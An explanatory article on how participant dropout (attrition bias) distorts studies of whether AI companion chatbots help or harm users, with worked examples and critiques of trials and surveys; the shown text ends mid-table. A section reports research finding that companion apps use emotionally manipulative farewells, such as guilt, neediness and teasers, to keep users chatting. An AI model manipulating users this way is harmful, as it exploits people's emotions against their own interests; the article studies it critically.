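# Attrition bias in judging whether AI companions help or harm their users

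## What is attrition bias, and why does it matter for AI companions?

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for company, emotional support or a relationship, whether or not its makers built it for that. Some products are made for this purpose, such as Replika and Xiaoice, which let users design a virtual friend or partner, and Character.AI, which offers personas ranging from fictional characters to mentors and lovers. Many people use general assistants instead. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 83% of American companion users had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and 8% had used Character.AI, though its broad definition of a companion user included people who chat with AI for amusement. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) covered a narrower question and found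 that 4% of US adults say they use chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice.

Researchers disagree about how AI companions affect people, mainly their loneliness, general wellbeing, dependence on the chatbot, and time spent with other people. Osmonbekov's *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (2026) describes a French experiment in which researchers asked half of 12,365 adults to hold personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days. That half ended the month lonelier and less satisfied with life than the control group, ate more meals alone and saw less of friends and family. Yet a pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults in New York talked to a chatbot reported a fall in loneliness. A 21-day trial with 183 participants, included in the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), found no overall effect on loneliness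 or human relationships. On dependence, the public-health researcher Linnea Laestadius warned in Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* (2025) that validation on demand at any hour carries an "incredible risk of dependency", but in the 21-day trial the control group's word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

These studies differ in product, population and length, which may explain much of the disagreement. Another possible source is participants dropping out before the end, which is harder to see because it leaves no trace in the results.

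Attrition, which epidemiologists also call loss to follow-up, is the loss of people from a dataset before researchers measure the outcome. It always reduces precision, since fewer answers remain to average. It also causes attrition bias, an error in the result itself, when the people who drop out differ from those who remain in ways that affect the result. In a study that compares groups, the rates of loss may also differ between them, which is called differential attrition. The Catalog of Bias entry *Attrition bias* makes such unequal losses part of its definition, but its own example shows that near-equal losses don't prevent the bias. A trial of aggressive treatment for kidney cancer lost 70% of the treated patients and 64% of the control group to toxicity, worsening disease or death. The remaining patients showed no difference in quality of life between the groups, but that comparison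 excluded everyone lost to the cancer or its treatment.

### Leaving the product and leaving the study

People use the word "dropout" for three different events, and much confusion follows.

A leaver is someone who stops using the product, by deleting the app or drifting away from it. People leave every day, whether or not anyone is running a study, and a leaver who is in a study may still answer every survey.

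When a person leaves a study and stops answering, he becomes a non-respondent. Nobody measures his outcome, though he may still talk to his AI companion every night.

A participant may also stay in the study but not use the product as assigned. For example, someone asked to chat daily might open the app only twice in a month, or someone in the control group might download a companion on her own. Both fill in the final questionnaire, so the researchers know their outcomes but have difficulty deciding what caused them. If half of a companion group hardly uses the companion, the group's average will understate the companion's effect, good or bad, on people who do use it.

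The events can overlap, but they are not interchangeable. A trial participant may abandon the app in the first week and still answer every survey. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the largest year-long survey of Character.AI users. It began with 1,182 users, and 439 of them responded again about a year later. The other 743, 63% of the original group, are non-respondents. Of the 439 who answered, 108 had stopped using Character.AI, so they are leavers whose wellbeing was recorded. The 743 must also include leavers, along with people who kept using the app, in unknown proportions.

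*The Law of Attrition* (Eysenbach, 2005), a paper on digital health, distinguishes "dropout attrition", where participants are lost to follow-up, from "nonusage attrition", where they stop using the product. It discusses a trial of MoodGYM, an online programme for depression. After six weeks, the researchers could still follow up 74.7% of the MoodGYM group, but only 22.5% had completed all five modules, so at least half of the group stayed in the study without finishing the programme. Eysenbach suspected that the two kinds of attrition usually occur together, because people who lose interest in a product soon lose interest in questionnaires about it. That is plausible for a self-help course but less obviously true of an AI companion, because someone absorbed in the product might have no patience for surveys.

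Standards for drug trials distinguish between stopping a treatment and withdrawing from the study. ICH (2020), the international council that harmonises these standards, treats stopping a treatment as an event that researchers must account for when they define the effect they want to estimate. It treats withdrawal from the study as a source of missing data, which the statistical analysis must address. Cochrane, which publishes the standard handbook for reviews of medical trials, also assesses departures from the assigned treatment separately from missing outcomes.

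The chatbot literature uses these terms more loosely, so readers need to check what a published "attrition rate" measures. In *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions*, Jabir, Lin and colleagues (2024) counted as attrition only participants who did not complete the assessment at the end of the intervention. Under that definition, a person who ignored the chatbot for eight weeks but completed the assessment did not drop out. Eysenbach would not call her a dropout either, but would count her under nonusage attrition.

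### How the same product can look helpful or harmful

Suppose 1,000 people start using a companion, and researchers measure their wellbeing at the start and a year later. Half improve by 6 points and half worsen by 6, so the true average change is 0.

If 60% of the people who got worse and 20% of those who got better drop out before the second measurement, 200 people who worsened and 400 who improved remain. Their average change is (400 × 6 − 200 × 6) / 600 = +2, so the companion seems to help. If the two dropout rates are swapped, the average is −2 and the companion seems to harm.

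| Who disappears | Improved and still measured | Worsened and still measured | Average change among those measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 40% of each half | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| 60% of those who worsened, 20% of those who improved | 400 | 200 | +2 |
| 20% of those who worsened, 60% of those who improved | 200 | 400 | −2 |

Both patterns are plausible. Someone upset by the conversations has a reason to delete the app, and so does someone who has made new friends and no longer needs it. In each version of the example where people drop out, 400 of the 1,000 participants do, so a reader who knew only that the study had lost 40% of its participants could not tell whether its result was accurate, too positive or too negative.

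The error equals the share of people missing multiplied by the difference between the average change among those measured and the average change among those missing. In the case where the companion looks helpful, the missing 400 consist of 300 people who worsened and 100 who improved, so their average change is −3. The average among those measured is +2, a difference of 5, and 40% of 5 is 2, so the result is off by 2. Researchers know the share of people missing and the average among those they measured, but not the average among the missing.

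Collecting more data of the same kind does not reduce the bias. With 600 respondents, the usual 95% confidence interval around +2 runs from about 1.5 to 2.5, which excludes the true value of 0. With a million users and the same pattern of loss, the interval would narrow around +2, and the wrong answer would look almost certain.

Cochrane rejects any fixed threshold for acceptable attrition, including the rule of thumb that a loss under 5% does little damage and a loss over 20% is a serious threat. In its counterexample, researchers have outcomes for 900 of 1,000 patients, and 18 of those 900 died, a death rate of 2%. If 20 of the 100 missing patients also died, the true rate is 3.8%, nearly double, even though only 10% of patients were lost. The same problem could arise in studies of AI companions because the gravest outcomes in dispute, such as severe dependence or a mental-health crisis,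 may also be rare. If they are, a few missed cases can outnumber all the recorded ones.

A control group does not remove the error by itself. A trial's companion group could lose 40% of its members in the pattern that produced +2, while its control group, whose wellbeing does not change on average, loses 40% at random. The trial would then show a 2-point benefit that does not exist, even though the loss rates match. A comparison that uses only the measured participants avoids this error if, within each group, a person's chance of going missing is unrelated to their true outcome.

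### Three classes of missing data

Whether missing outcomes bias a study's results therefore depends on why they are missing. In *Inference and Missing Data*, the statistician Donald Rubin (1976) worked out when an analyst can safely ignore the process that removed the data. Statisticians now sort that process into three classes derived from his paper, although Rubin did not use one of the labels, "missing completely at random", in 1976 (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013, *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*). The definitions use Y, a person's outcome at follow-up; X, everything the researchers recorded about that person; and the probability that the person answers.

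*Missing completely at random* means that the probability of answering depends on neither X nor Y. Van Buuren, in *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, gives the example of a weighing scale whose batteries run out. In a study of AI companions, a server fault might delete a random tenth of the follow-up surveys. The remaining surveys would still be a fair sample, and their average would be off only by chance.

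*Missing at random* means that the probability of answering depends on X but, once X is known, not on Y. The name is misleading because the loss need not look random. Suppose researchers recorded everyone's age, and users under 25 answer the follow-up half as often as older users. Suppose also that among people of the same age, answering is unrelated to how lonely they have become. The plain average will be wrong if young users fare differently from older ones, but an analyst can correct it by letting the young users who answered stand in for those who did not.

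*Missing not at random* means that the probability of answering still depends on Y after allowing for everything in X. For example, two users might be the same age, equally lonely at the start, and chat for the same number of hours. One becomes much lonelier during the year and finds it too painful to answer a questionnaire about it, while the other does not become much lonelier and answers. The records show no difference between them, so researchers can't assume that people who didn't answer ended up as lonely as similar people who did.

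Whether outcomes are missing at random depends on what the study recorded as well as on who dropped out. In the 1,000-user example, suppose that the companion helped everyone who lived with others and harmed everyone who lived alone, and that within each group people dropped out by chance. The missing outcomes are missing at random if the first survey asked about living arrangements, and missing not at random if it didn't.

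### Why the data cannot settle which class applies

Researchers can partly check whether dropout is random. If users who were lonelier at the first survey answered the second one less often, their outcomes are not missing completely at random, and a simple regression of second-survey response on the recorded data will show it. Carpenter and Smuk (2021), in *Missing data*, recommend starting with such a regression, but warn that finding no such pattern proves little, because whether users respond may depend on the missing outcome itself, which researchers can't include in the regression.

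It is harder to tell whether outcomes are missing at random or not at random. Suppose the 1,000 users in the earlier example are alike in everything the researchers recorded. The dataset contains 400 improvements of 6 points, 200 declines of 6 points, and 400 blanks. If the blanks are missing at random, the missing outcomes have the same two-to-one mix as the answers, and the true average is +2. If people who got worse tended to avoid the survey, the missing outcomes might be 300 declines and 100 improvements, and the true average is 0. If they are all declines, it is −1.2. No test on the 600 answers can favour one of these accounts over another, because they differ only in the missing outcomes.

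Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved that this holds in general, not only in small examples. They split any statistical model in which outcomes are missing not at random into two parts. The first describes the observed data, including who answered. The second describes the unseen outcomes, given the observed data. Only the first part can be checked against the data, so an analyst can replace the second with the version that missing at random would require. The new model will fit the observed data exactly as well as the original but predict different values for the people who are missing.

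Statisticians have published tests of one class against the other, but these tests rely on an added assumption, such as the shape the full set of outcomes would have if nobody had dropped out. *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (Morikawa, Kano and Sugasawa, 2026) develops a test of a related, weaker condition. Morikawa and colleagues state that missing at random cannot generally be verified from the observed data and that a test needs assumptions of this sort. The result is therefore only as reliable as the assumption, which concerns outcomes that nobody observed.

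So analysts have to judge whether data are missing not at random from what they know about the people and the subject. *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses* gives the example of adolescents who worry about the confidentiality of their answers on smoking. An analyst who knows this should consider that data on cannabis use may be missing not at random. Answers may also be missing not at random when a survey asks people how much they depend on a chatbot, or whether they have stopped seeing their friends, because those with the most to admit have the most reason not to reply.

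## How many people drop out, and who are they?

For AI companions, that judgement has to start from evidence about how many people drop out and who they are. Little of this evidence concerns companions, and most of it comes from digital health, where researchers have spent two decades studying dropout from websites and apps meant to help with depression, panic, smoking and drinking.

### Losses in digital health

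In 2005 Eysenbach proposed a "law of attrition", under which a substantial share of participants in any trial of an online health programme will stop using the programme, stop answering the researchers, or both. Of the 1,161 people who began a 12-week online programme for panic disorder, 12 completed it. Of 19,607 casual visitors to the open version of MoodGYM, 97 (0.5%) finished all five modules, compared with 22.5% of participants in the trial of the same programme. Eysenbach pointed to "push" factors in the trial, such as research assistants contacting participants, though people who volunteer for a trial are probably also more determined than casual visitors.

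Later data on phone apps looked similar. Baumel, Muench and colleagues (2019), in *Objective User Engagement With Mental Health Apps*, obtained a year of usage records for 93 Android apps, each with at least 10,000 installs. For the median app, 3.9% of new users opened it on day 15 and 3.3% on day 30. These figures count only people who opened the app on that day, so someone who used it once a week would usually count as absent. The two peer-support apps, the closest in the sample to a companion, had a higher median, 8.9% on day 30.

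Trials lose far fewer people than this, partly because they count people who don't complete questionnaires, not people who stop using the app. Baumel and colleagues add that trials offer contact with staff and often payment, and tend to recruit people who are unusually likely to persist. The largest recent collection, *Identifying what works in mental health apps through meta-regression analyses* (Kraiss, Fiß and colleagues, 2026), combined 169 trials with 41,807 participants. After about six weeks, 28.0% of people in the app groups and 23.7% in the comparison groups had dropped out. Kraiss and colleagues rated only 47% of the trials as having a low risk of bias from dropout.

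Dropout varies widely around those averages. Among studies covered by *Retention and Engagement in Culturally Adapted Digital Mental Health Interventions*, a 2026 review, loss to follow-up ranged from 5.3% to 87%, and several studies did not report it. *Effects, Acceptability, and Use*, a Dutch trial of an app to reduce drinking among adolescents and young adults, lost 63.1% of its 4,795 participants in the first week and 96% by week 33, although the researchers had offered rewards for staying.

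When an app's makers or researchers rely on ordinary users to return for assessment, dropout falls somewhere between these extremes. *Improving Mental Health and Well-Being Through the Paradym App* reported significant improvements in anxiety, depression, life satisfaction and wellbeing, but measured them only in the 787 of 3,237 users who returned to repeat the assessments. Those 787 had been using the app for 215 days on average, compared with 36 days for everyone else.

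Public data on how many people stop using companion apps are poor. Kapex's *Retention Benchmarks for AI Companion Apps*, a vendor's blog post that attributes its numbers to analytics firms, reports that 60–70% of users leave within a week and 5–15% remain at day 30. These figures are a rough guide at best. DatingNews, a trade site, cites a 2026 report by the analytics firm Sensor Tower as showing that dating apps still retain new users better than AI companions do. Both accounts suggest that most people who try a companion soon stop.

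The dropout rate was much lower in the year-long Character.AI survey, where about a quarter of those who answered the second time had quit. The two rates are compatible. The survey enrolled existing users, who had already passed the early weeks when most people leave, and those who later quit may have been less inclined to answer again.

Dropout is also harder to measure for general assistants. Apptopia (2026), a market data firm, estimated that 46% of people using Anthropic's assistant Claude lapsed within 30 days, down from 55% earlier. But a person who stops confiding in an assistant may keep using it for work. The company would still count that person as a retained customer, although a study of companionship would need to count them as having dropped out.

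### Trials of mental health chatbots

The best evidence on chatbots specifically comes from Jabir and colleagues, who pooled 41 randomised trials of chatbots that deliver mental health programmes. On average, 21.84% of the people assigned to a chatbot did not complete the final assessment. The average was 18.05% in the 26 trials that lasted up to eight weeks and 26.59% in the 15 longer ones. Losses in individual trials ranged from zero to 71%. The average for short trials may be too low, because small trials with heavy losses appear to be missing from the published record.

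The chatbot groups lost a larger share of their members than the control groups. Across all the trials, the odds of dropping out were 1.28 times as high with a chatbot (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.48). At that ratio, if 20% of a control group dropped out, about 24% of the chatbot group would. The difference was clear in the longer trials, where the ratio was 1.33. In the short trials the ratio was 1.22, but the confidence interval (0.99 to 1.50) just includes 1, which would mean no difference.

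In the short trials, the dropout ratio was 1.52 when controls were on a waiting list and 0.96 when they had an alternative, such as self-help material. People on a waiting list have a reason to keep in touch, because they get the chatbot at the end, while people who already have it and find it dull have no such reason to stay. So a chatbot group can lose more people than a waiting list even if the chatbot upset no one.

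The way a trial was run predicted dropout better than any known characteristic of its participants. Trials that enrolled people only remotely lost 28% of the participants assigned to a chatbot, compared with 15% in trials that offered enrolment in person. Among the longer trials, dropout was 16% for chatbots that let users track their symptoms and 33% for those that didn't. Human support was also associated with lower dropout in the longer trials, but not when Jabir and colleagues analysed trials of all lengths together. These comparisons are between whole trials, which differed in many other ways. For example, several of the programmes with human support served patients who were already seeing a therapist and may have stayed because of the therapist.

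No participant characteristic reliably predicted dropout, although only 16 of the 41 trials looked for one. More severe symptoms at the start were associated with dropout in two of the six short trials that tested for this link and in none of the six long trials that did.

These trials are an imperfect guide to companions. They date from June 2022 or earlier, and 29 of the 41 chatbots followed fixed rules. All 41 offered some form of treatment or training, which a user can finish, while companion use has no set endpoint.

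More recent trials have tested generative chatbots, which compose their own replies, and in some of them dropout differed widely between groups. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, a meta-analysis of 12 studies, flagged two for differential attrition of 34% and 24%, well above its warning level of 15%. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 147 adults to a generative therapy chatbot, to ChatGPT or to no chatbot for three weeks. Dropout was substantially higher in the therapy chatbot group, though in a trial of this size the differences could be due to chance (P = .08). In that group 39% completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. These percentages are not quite comparable, because the researchers could track sessions in the therapy app but relied on weekly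 confirmation from the people using ChatGPT.

### The people whom trials lose

*Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being* (Tong, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes its missing participants more fully than most trials do. The trial randomised 285 adults in Hong Kong to a chatbot group or a waiting list. The chatbot group received ten short scripted conversations, one a day, on subjects such as stress, anger and loneliness. By the one-month follow-up, 51 people (17.9%) had dropped out, 38 of the 140 in the chatbot group (27%) and 13 of the 145 on the waiting list (9%).

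The people who dropped out were more depressed and anxious at the first survey than those who stayed. Their depression scores averaged 9.57 on a scale from 0 to 27, compared with 7.03 for those who stayed. Their anxiety scores averaged 11.22 on a scale from 0 to 21, compared with 7.33. Moderate anxiety begins at 10 on that scale, so the average score was in the moderate range for people who dropped out and in the mild range for those who stayed.

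This loss made the chatbot look more effective. The average depression score in its group fell by 0.95 points, from 7.80 at the start, when all 140 people answered, to 6.85 at one month, when 102 did. The average would have fallen even if nobody's mood had changed, because people with higher scores had dropped out. Tong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that uses the earlier answers of people who later dropped out. They estimated an improvement of 0.50 points, about half as much, and found no difference in depression between the two groups at one month.

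Even the smaller figure depends on how the 38 missing people fared after their last answers. If they deteriorated more than those answers would suggest, 0.50 is too favorable. They could also have improved, since people who score badly once often score better the next time, as a bad spell passes. Tong and colleagues ran no exit survey, so they do not know why these people left.

Other recent trials also lost people who were worse off at the start. In *Effectiveness and Lessons Learned From an Occupational E-Mental Health Intervention*, a workplace trial in several European countries, those who dropped out had started with more depression, anxiety and stress, and more absence from work. In the Dutch alcohol trial, heavier drinkers were more likely to drop out. These trials make it a fair working assumption that studies of mental health tools lose the worse-off more often than the better-off,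 but it is not a rule, since the results that Jabir and colleagues collected were mostly null. Companions may well differ, because a lonely person may find a course of exercises too much effort and still have every reason to keep talking to a companion.

### Why people leave a companion

How people felt at the start of a trial does not show whether they later got better or worse. Their reasons for leaving are better evidence, but trials seldom record them. *Psychological eHealth Interventions for Patients With Cardiovascular Diseases*, a 2025 review, counted 231 dropouts from the intervention groups of its trials and listed 225 of them only as leaving for unspecified reasons unrelated to health.

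Research on people who give up AI companions has barely begun. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of posts in five Reddit communities, describes itself as the first systematic examination of the subject. The evidence so far is mainly interviews and online posts, which can show that some people leave for a particular reason, but not how common that reason is. If the people who leave a companion also stop answering surveys, researchers can still work out the direction in which each reason would bias the results.

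Some people leave because their lives have improved. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), based on interviews with 16 young adults who had romantic relationships with AI companions, found that some relied on the companion less once their exams were over or their social lives had picked up. A teenager quoted in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) stopped role-playing with a bot after finding a boyfriend, because "I had the real thing". When such people drop out of a study, the remaining users look worse off than the full group would, and the companion looks less helpful or more harmful. The companion may not have caused the improvement, though, since exams also end for people who don't use chatbots.

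Boredom and disappointment are probably more common reasons for leaving. Among the 16 interviewees, one man confided less in his companion because she kept forgetting what he had told her, and one woman began to doubt that a romance with an AI could be authentic. Some of the teenagers on Reddit gave up Character.AI because they found it too censored. Others leave after the company changes or withdraws the companion. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) found that the most common reason for these disruptions was safety or regulatory compliance.

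People who quit because they lost interest have probably changed little. If so, leaving them out exaggerates the average change, whether the remaining users got better or worse. Suppose 400 of 1,000 users improve by 3 points and the other 600 quit unchanged. The true average is +1.2, but a survey of the remaining users would give +3. If the 400 had worsened by 3 points instead, the survey would exaggerate the harm by the same amount.

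The Character.AI survey offers some support for the idea that casual users drift away. Zhang and colleagues found that people who interacted more intensively with the chatbot at the start were more likely to be using it a year later, with an odds ratio of 1.95. How much they used it for companionship and how much they disclosed about themselves made no detectable difference. The analysis covers only the people who answered the second survey.

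Some disappointments are more serious, however. *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) reports an interview with a user who had designed a shy, introverted friend on Xingye and stopped using the app after the platform's policies gradually changed him. She compared it to suddenly losing a close friend. She belongs with the users who left worse off, even if a form would record her reason for leaving as dissatisfaction with the product.

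People also quit because they believe the companion is harming them, and their absence makes it look safer than it is. One teenager left Character.AI after realising they had spent a whole summer talking to AI instead of getting closer to a real relationship. One of the 16 young adults called the relationship unhealthy. But other teenagers wrote to ask for help because they wanted to stop and could not. The most dependent users may be the last to leave, in which case a survey of current users would include too many of them. Such a survey could overstate dependence because less dependent users have left, and understate distress because some distressed users have left too.

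Money is another plausible reason for dropping out, but there is less evidence for it. Eysenbach hypothesised that people who have paid for a programme in full are less likely to abandon it than people who pay as they go. Someone who cancels a subscription after losing a job is likely to be doing badly for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. When she leaves, the remaining subscribers look better off on average, and a company that compared them with the general public could mistake the effect of a steady income for an effect of its product. A trial that provides the companion free of charge avoids losing people for this reason.

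Finally, some users die. Bereaved parents have sued Character.AI and OpenAI, alleging that chatbots contributed to their children's suicides. These lawsuits don't establish what caused the deaths or how often such deaths occur. The cases came to light because families went to court. In a follow-up survey, a user who has died is counted as a non-respondent unless the researchers check death records or contact relatives. Ordinary trials can miss serious harms for the same reason. Tong and colleagues reported no serious adverse events, but they relied on participants to report them, and 51 of the 285 had stopped responding by the end.

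### How product design changes who leaves

Companies also influence who leaves. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had a language model play the user in short conversations, ended each one with a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and collected 200 replies per app. Two people judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. In some replies, the companion protested that the user was leaving too soon or said it needed them. In others, it hinted that it had more to tell the user or described grabbing them by the arm.

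When users were leaving, 37.4% of the replies on the five commercial companion apps were manipulative. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which was designed for mental wellness, produced no manipulative replies, so this manipulation is a design choice.

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied at random with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative ones, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. After the neutral farewell, they stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. They stayed longer after all five manipulative farewells. The most effective was a teaser, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", after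 which people stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.60 messages on average. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the teaser worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it does not need an established relationship.

Curiosity explained why the teaser kept people talking, and anger explained some of the extra messages that the other replies provoked. The people who stayed were not enjoying themselves more. In about three quarters of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, the person said again that they wanted to leave. Time spent in an app is therefore a poor sign that the app helps its users.

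Over a longer period, the tactics may differ in which users they keep. De Freitas and colleagues showed another 1,137 people one of the farewells and asked how likely they would be to give up the app, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 46 after a neutral reply, 70 after "I exist solely for you" and a plea not to leave, and 74 after the companion grabbed the user's arm. After the teaser it was 43, about the same as after the neutral reply. A clingy companion may drive off people who notice and resent the pressure and keep those who tolerate or like it, while a teasing one may delay people from leaving without putting them off. This is an inference, because the participants read about an imaginary app and nobody followed real users to see who quit.

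If such tactics do affect long-term use, they can change how a product appears in a survey of its current users. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, 300 who worsened and 100 who improved dropped out, and the remaining 600 showed an average gain of 2. A rival companion could have the same effect on each person but use farewells that keep half of the departing users who had worsened. Its survey would then include 350 people who worsened and 400 who improved, with an average gain of only 0.4. If the farewells instead kept half of the departing users who had improved, the average gain would be 2.3.

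## Whom do surveys of current users and company data miss?

A survey of current AI companion users misses people who quit before it began. Researchers running a trial can count their dropouts because they enrolled those people first, but a survey of current users provides no such count. Even if everyone surveyed answers every question, the survey may miss most of the people who ever tried the product.

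Suppose 100 people start using an AI companion each month. Half stop after a month and half after a year. At any time there are 50 short-term users and 600 long-term ones, so long-term users make up 92% of current users but only half of those who start. Suppose also that the companion soon leaves short-term users 3 points worse off and long-term users 1 point better off. The average effect on people who start is −1, but a survey of current users would show an average gain of about 0.7. If the survey included only people with more than a month of use, it would exclude the short-term users and show a gain of 1. If the signs of the two effects were reversed, these surveys would show average harm even though the average effect on people who start was positive.

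Most surveys of companion users require a minimum period of use, which sensibly keeps out people who barely know the product. But if the rough retention figures for companion apps are even close to right, a one-month minimum excludes the great majority of people who start.

Epidemiologists call this problem prevalent-user bias. A prevalent user is someone already taking a drug when a study begins. Wayne Ray described two faults in studies of prevalent users in *Evaluating Medication Effects Outside of Clinical Trials* (2003). Such studies miss harms that occur soon after people start, because the people harmed have often stopped taking the drug. They also record people's circumstances after the drug has had time to change them, so statistically adjusting for those circumstances can remove part of the drug's effect.

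Hormone therapy for menopause is the best-known case of prevalent-user bias. In the Nurses' Health Study, a long-running American cohort, women taking hormones had about 40% less coronary heart disease than women who had never taken them. But when the Women's Health Initiative randomly assigned some 16,600 women to combined hormones or a placebo, the hormones raised the risk by 24% over about five years and by 81% in the first year. Many current users in the cohort had already passed that first year. When Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the cohort in 2008, following women from the time they started hormones, they estimated a 42% higher risk in the first two years, though with a wide margin of error. Women who chose hormones also tended to be healthier, and the trial's participants were older, so prevalent-user bias was not the only cause of the conflict. Unlike in companion surveys, researchers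 in the cohort study kept recording heart attacks after women stopped taking hormones.

### Surveys of people who stayed

The most detailed companion survey is *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which Nature Human Behaviour published in 2026. The researchers used Prolific, an online panel that pays people to take part in research, to recruit American adults who use Character.AI. Of 2,836 people who enrolled, 1,417 qualified and 1,131 finished. To qualify, a person had to have used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three chatbots. Half of the final sample had used it for over a year. The survey therefore left out people who quit early and people devoted to a single character, who might be the most attached users.

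People who used the chatbots more intensively reported higher wellbeing (a standardised coefficient of 0.27). But at any given intensity, the 11.8% who used them mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing than the rest (−0.48), and the gap was wider among heavy users. Zhang and colleagues state that a single survey cannot establish cause, but the headline of Stanford HAI's announcement, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), suggests a causal effect.

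Attrition could also explain the survey's finding that people who had been on the platform longer used it more intensively. The researchers read this as a possible cycle in which use deepens over time, but the same pattern would appear if nobody's use changed and light users quit sooner. The year-long follow-up of Character.AI users did find that lighter users were more likely to have stopped. Zhang and colleagues recommend comparing short-term with long-term users as a source of stronger causal evidence, but this would be risky because the long-term group has already lost more of the people who would quit.

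Ray's second fault may be present too. The main analyses adjust for whether a person is single, and some adjust for the number of close friends and relatives. These adjustments make the comparison fairer if lonely people turn to chatbots, but they hide part of the harm if chatbot use leads people to lose friends or partners. The survey recorded only how many friends people had at the time, so researchers can't use it to distinguish the two cases.

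The researchers offered $20 to survey participants who would install a browser extension and share chats of their choosing, and 237 did so. According to the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), participants were more likely to donate chats if they had lower wellbeing or confided more in chatbots. So the finding that 80% of donated sessions involved seeking emotional support probably describes a more troubled group than the full sample. It is unclear whether donors were also heavier users, because the supplement's text contradicts its regression table.

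Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for this with a Heckman selection model, which estimated each person's chance of donating from their age, gender, relationship status and time on the platform, then adjusted the results accordingly. At best, this correction makes the donors representative of the 1,131 people who answered. The model had no data on anyone who had already left Character.AI.

Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, surveyed 404 people who had used companion chatbots at least weekly for a month or more. They aimed for at least 385 participants to keep the margin of error to 5%, but that margin covers only chance variation in sampling and doesn't account for the absence of people who had stopped using chatbots. Neither frequency of use nor session length directly predicted loneliness, but problematic use, such as difficulty cutting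 down, was associated with it.

Attrition could have produced that null result. Suppose some people keep using a companion because they enjoy long sessions, others keep using it because they are lonely and have nobody else to talk to, and everyone else quits. The remaining light users would then be mostly lonely people, which could cancel out a real tendency for long sessions to go with loneliness.

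Liu and colleagues also sorted their participants into seven types, ranging from people who gained social confidence to people at risk of further isolation. This is good evidence that current users differ, but it cannot show how common each type is among everyone who starts, and it could not identify people who quit in the second week as a separate type. The same limit applies to the survey's data on motives. About 31% of the answers on why people first tried a chatbot concerned curiosity about the technology, and 12% concerned companionship. If people who start out of curiosity quit soonest, curiosity would make up an even larger share of the answers from everyone who started.

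*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024) had a large influence on claims that AI companions help their users. In late 2021, before today's language models, Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who had used Replika for more than a month. The students were lonelier than students in general but felt well supported, and 30 of them (3%) reported that Replika had stopped them from thinking about suicide. These reports of help deserve to be taken seriously, but they can't establish the rate of suicides prevented or whether Replika helped more than it harmed, because the sample left out students who had felt worse and deleted the app and students who had died.

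### The Reddit study

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, studied Replika users through their Reddit posts rather than questionnaires. They searched Replika's main forum and found 3,451 users who had written phrases such as "my Replika". They took each user's first post in any Replika forum as the starting point and collected everything the person had written on Reddit in the year before and the year after. They then matched these users with people who had posted similar amounts in similar language but wrote about ChatGPT and its rivals, about voice assistants, or about neither. Matching left 1,984 Replika users.

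The study used classifiers, programs trained to sort text, to estimate how many of each person's posts suggested loneliness or suicidal thoughts. Relative to all three comparison groups, signs of loneliness rose among the Replika users by an estimated 63% to 106%, and signs of suicidal thoughts rose by 28% to 52%. Because the study compares each person before and after, it can separate a change from a long-standing difference better than a single survey can.

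But the starting point is a person's first post, and some people had probably used Replika for months by then, so part of their "before" year already included it. A particular event may also have prompted the first post. In February 2023 Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay, which distressed many users, and someone who first posted that month may have done so because their companion had just changed drastically. In the study, that grief would then appear as a change that followed taking up Replika.

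The choice of phrase also matters, because a person who tried the app for a weekend is unlikely to write about "my Replika". People who stop posting disappear from the results, whether or not they still use the companion. The main regression uses daily data, so someone who posts on 200 days supplies many more observations than someone who goes quiet after a week. The study overstates the rise in distress if people go quiet because their lives have filled up, and understates it if they have withdrawn from everyone or died. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit over-represents vocal and highly involved users, but they don't discuss users who go silent in their limitations. They do call for research on people who end a relationship with a companion.

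### Must surveys of current users flatter companions?

The Character.AI survey found lower wellbeing among people who came for companionship, even though surveying only current users seems likely to make a product look better, since people who disliked it have left. Suppose such a survey finds that companionship users average 4.0 on a wellbeing scale and that other users, whose wellbeing has never changed, average 4.5. At least four different histories among the companionship users would produce that result.

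| What happened to people who started using the chatbot for companionship | Average at the start | Average now, leavers included | Average now, current users only | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lost 0.5 points and nobody left | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | −0.5 |
| They were unhappier to begin with, and nothing changed | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
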